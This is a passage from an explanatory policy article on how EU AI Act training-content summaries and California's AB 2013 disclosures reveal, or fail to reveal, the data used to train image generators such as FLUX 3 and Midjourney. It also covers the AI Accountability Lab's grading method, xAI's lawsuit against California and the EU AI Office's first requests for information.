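California would probably enforce AB 2013 through its general unfair competition law. AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies and covers earlier systems than the European law does, so it may be useful for older image generators. Its main weakness is that the term "high-level summary" is so vague that a developer can address the question about sources by writing "the public web".

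### What a photographer learns about FLUX 3

Suppose the photographer has 2,000 pictures on her website, and newspapers and clients have published some of them on theirs. She starts with FLUX 3, which Black Forest Labs released on 16 July 2026.

Anyone who wants to read a summary first has to find it. Maynard points out in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that there is no official register, so each company publishes its summaries wherever it likes. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is version 1.0, dated 1 August. The company therefore seems to have missed the deadline by about two weeks, although it published before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules.

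Black Forest Labs ticked the box for more than 1 billion images. It also confirmed that it had used public datasets, but wrote "N/a" in the space for large ones. Taken literally, this means that no dataset supplied more than 3 percent of its public images. If it used $N$ public image datasets, then

$$0.03\,N \ge 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge 34$$

If there were exactly 34 datasets, they would all have to be almost the same size. Real datasets range from about a million pictures to several billion, so the company would probably need many more than 34. It may have used that many, but it may also have misunderstood the question or chosen not to answer it. It names only one public dataset, Egocentric-100K from the company Build AI, as an example.

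Black Forest Labs also answered "No" to the question about crawlers, so it gives no list of websites. The photographer can't conclude from this that pictures from her website weren't used. The company obtained some of its data through "confidential commercial agreements and data access partnerships", and a supplier could have collected her pictures from the web before selling them. The question about crawlers covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. A ready-made collection belongs under private data, where the developer doesn't have to name a confidential source.

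The company could probably give her a better answer than it does. It writes that it consults a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding whether to exclude data from certain websites, so it must know which websites at least some of its data came from.

On opt-outs, Black Forest Labs writes only that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures" to comply with the law. If the photographer has opted out of AI training, she can't tell whether any supplier noticed.

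Her pictures could also have influenced FLUX 3 through older models, because Black Forest Labs trained it partly on pictures generated by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. Companies filling in the template are supposed to link to those models' own summaries where they exist, but Black Forest Labs gives no links. FLUX.1 came out before August 2025, so its summary isn't due until 2027, and outside researchers have been unable to find one for FLUX.2.

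The company's answers on the form also seem to contradict each other. It answered "No" when asked about other sources, a category that includes data labelled by people it hired, but elsewhere it describes labels created by people and pictures that vendors made to order.

### What she learns about Midjourney

Midjourney uses crawlers, so it should have listed the most important domain names it crawled. The template asks for names like "example.com", but Midjourney wrote that they include ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Well over 100 million domain names end in ".com", so if the photographer's is one of them, she can't tell from this answer whether Midjourney crawled her site.

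Midjourney's wording on opt-outs is slightly inconsistent. The company writes in one place that its crawlers are designed to respect robots.txt files, and in another that it honoured them "where appropriate", without explaining when that was. Unlike Black Forest Labs, Midjourney hasn't signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on opt-outs.

The next table separates what these companies failed to answer from what the template never asked them.

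| What she wants to know | FLUX 3 | Midjourney V8 | Did the template require more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets the company used | One example | None named | Probably, for both |
| Which websites it crawled | None, by its own account | ".com, .org, and .net" | Yes, for Midjourney |
| Who supplied private data | Confidential | Confidential | No, unless the names were already public |
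| When it collected the data | Latest acquisition in June 2026 | Crawling since 2023; data used as late as March 2026 | Largely answered |
| Whether it respected her opt-out | Suppliers take various measures | Robots.txt, "where appropriate" | More detail about the measures |
| Whether it used a particular picture | No answer | No answer | No |

She learns more if she has uploaded her pictures to one of these services. Midjourney confirms that it trained on text and images from people's use of its models. Black Forest Labs writes that it may have used such data from customers who didn't opt out. Neither company mentions a way to ask about a particular website or picture.

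### The same companies' Californian statements

The photographer could also look for the missing information in what the companies published in California. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) covers the whole FLUX family in three paragraphs. The company last revised it on 9 June, five weeks before the release of FLUX 3, so it can't be read as a second description of that model.

The Californian statement lists data from third parties, labelling services, paid contractors and users, as well as synthetic and internal data. It doesn't mention public datasets, which the company says it used for FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs may have started using them only for the newer model, or it may have left them out of the statement. The statement gives the size as "billions of tokens", although California asks for the number of data points, which most people would take to mean pictures. It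 doesn't cover whether any of the data is under copyright, which is one of the 12 topics. It does include when the company began collecting data, in about 2024, which is missing from the European form.

Midjourney's California statement is more detailed than Black Forest Labs' and isn't limited to the V8 models. In it, Midjourney says it began collecting data in 2022, but on the European form it gives the period of crawling as "2023 to present". Both can be true if the V8 models use only later crawls. The photographer still can't tell whether pictures collected in 2022 went into V8 by another route, such as a public dataset.

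Midjourney also tells Californians that its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright and is used under fair use". It doesn't mention fair use in the European summary, where an American legal defence would be of little help. For the photographer, this is the plainest admission in any of the four documents that a company trained on protected works without licences for all of them, but it doesn't identify any of those works.

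### Licensed pictures and Instagram posts

Bria's FIBO is an easier case because Bria describes all its training images as licensed. If that is true, a photographer who has never licensed her work, directly or through an agency, can be fairly confident that Bria didn't use it. A photographer who sells through several agencies would want to know which of them supplied Bria, but a developer that relies entirely on licences could fill in the template properly without naming its suppliers.

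Meta's summary for its Muse Image generator is useful to people who post publicly on Instagram and Facebook. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists public posts from both platforms among the training data, so a photographer who posts her work publicly there has good reason to think that Meta may have used it. The rest of the summary is less helpful. Meta gives the size of the data in tokens and combines images with video, so there is no figure for images alone. It also links to a page about its crawlers instead of listing domains.

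### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the method, which consists of 242 questions about the form. The answers produce one grade for transparency, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, which covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

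According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, each question has a weight from 1 to 25, which the researchers chose by judging how much the answer matters. The percentage score is

$$100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$ and $m_i$ is the result, from 0 for a failure to 1 for full marks. The sums cover only questions that apply. If a section had two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a company that satisfied only the first would score 96 percent and one that satisfied only the second would score 4. An A+ requires at least 95 percent, a B+ 80, a B 75, a C+ 60, a C 50, a D+ 40 and a D 25.

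The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gave these grades to image generators as of early December 2026:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria | B+ | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX 3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2 | Microsoft | C+ | D+ |
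| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| V8 models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Bria and Adobe, which advertise the origins of their data, have the best grades for usefulness. The law has also produced some documents that probably wouldn't exist otherwise. For example, OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 has no section on training data, but there is now at least a public summary.

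The researchers grade the documents without verifying that their contents are true. They don't have access to the training data, so they assume that an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. A developer could therefore get a high grade by inventing a neat, complete and consistent account.

A summary can also score well without helping the photographer, as the section scores in the AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026) show.

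| Section | Black Forest Labs' answer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | No large ones; one example | 100% | 100% |
| Private data | Confidential suppliers | 62% | 100% |
| Crawled websites | No crawlers | 100% | Not applicable |
| User data | Possibly used, subject to opt-outs | 45% | 75% |
| Synthetic and other data | Pictures from its own models | 89% | 50% |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | Suppliers' measures; a link to a policy | 75% | 22% |
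| Whole summary | | 76% | 59% |

The researchers gave full marks to the section on public datasets, although it names only one. They also gave full marks to the "No" on crawlers, which made most of that section's 46 questions irrelevant. Under this method, a developer that buys its pictures from a secretive supplier can score higher than one that crawls the web and describes the crawl imperfectly. The researchers also gave the summary full marks for consistency, despite its conflicting answers about human labelling.

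The grades are still a reasonable measure of how carefully a company filled in the form, and the low score for opt-outs identifies a real weakness. But the photographer would do better to read the sections that concern her. If she posts on Instagram, Meta's summary is more useful to her than FLUX 3's, even though Meta's got a D+ and FLUX 3's got a C.

### Missing summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries of any kind in January 2026, after an exhaustive search. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any. The lab had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December. Some of the increase comes from new models and longer searching, but developers were probably also responding to upcoming enforcement. Microsoft has even published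 summaries for language models from 2023, which weren't due until next August.

The lab also lists 46 models that, in its preliminary view, should have a summary but don't seem to. They include four versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and Bria's FIBO 1.5. So Bria and Black Forest Labs, two of the image developers with the highest grades for transparency, appear to be missing summaries. Some summaries may also exist that nobody has found. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes finding some by accident, and finding OpenAI's on a general help page instead of with its model documentation.

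The list of missing summaries is incomplete. Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Z-Image, which came out after the duty began, are on neither list. Google's Nano Banana 2 is also absent from both, though Google may intend its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family to cover it.

None of the summaries the lab had evaluated by 7 August named the websites a developer had crawled. The template asks for these names, which are the information copyright owners can most easily act on. Most developers named Common Crawl but didn't say which dated version they had used, so website owners can't look up whether that version includes their pages.

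### Developers' objections

Developers have some fair complaints about the template. Soon after the template was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the rule on the top 10 percent of domains didn't make clear whether to make one list or separate lists for text, images and video, or how to measure the amount of content. This matters to photographers because a single high-resolution photograph can take up more storage than a thousand pages of plain text. Picture sites would therefore rank high on a combined list measured in bytes, but they could fall far below news archives and forums if the developer counted files.

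Companies that release many models also face more paperwork. A company that keeps training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. Several models can share a summary if its contents would be identical for each, and a summary for a derived model need only describe the additional data. Google publishes some summaries for whole families of models. The lab objects that this hides differences in training, and notes that Anthropic and Mistral often reveal such differences by publishing separate summaries.

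Cost is a weaker reason for leaving out the names of sources. Tech Policy Press argues that well-funded companies should be able to do what smaller developers have done. The Swiss Apertus project, for example, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The comparison is a little unfair, because a project that uses only downloadable datasets can just list them. But a company that kept the addresses it crawled can easily use software to add up the content from each domain.

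Open Future suggested in December 2025 that companies were also playing a "game of chicken", in which none wanted to publish the first complete summary. A company that lists its sources while its rivals don't makes itself an easier target for lawsuits. This is a good argument for enforcing the rule on everyone at once rather than having no rule.

### xAI's suit against California

xAI has made the most complete legal case against compulsory disclosure. It sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Popular AI, xAI makes three claims:

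- The law forces the company to speak about how it builds its Grok models, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
- It is too vague for a developer to know what it must publish.
- It takes the company's trade secrets, which are a form of property, without compensation.

California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, like other disclosures companies must make to customers. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's description of them as "classic commercial speech", which has weaker constitutional protection. The state adds that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that accurate information about commercial products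 helps people make decisions, and that the law doesn't seem to burden xAI's own speech unduly.

The vagueness claim is the most interesting one for image developers. xAI, like Black Forest Labs and Midjourney, has already published a statement under California's law that names only broad groups of data. If such statements satisfy the law, few secrets are at risk, but the public learns little. If California could require developers to name every source, the summaries would be much more useful and xAI's fears more realistic. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, which is more plausible for an obscure archive than for a large public website.

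On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). At the appeal hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

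The appeal court hadn't published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will concern only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the main case is on hold until then. AB 2013 remains in force.

### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office spent the first year helping developers comply and holding technical discussions with them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title suggests.

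More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the companies included developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. She didn't name them. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

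A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine for not answering. The Commission can also order a developer to take specific measures and fine it for breaking the rules themselves. No fine over a training summary seems to be public yet, and in early December the lab's website still described the AI Office as investigating. The AI Office has also opened a channel for complaints.

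Strict enforcement would help the photographer more with Midjourney than with Black Forest Labs. The AI Office could insist that Midjourney replace ".com, .org, and .net" with an actual list of websites, which might include hers. If Black Forest Labs really used no crawlers for FLUX 3, the AI Office can't demand a list of websites under the template, and the company doesn't have to name its confidential suppliers.
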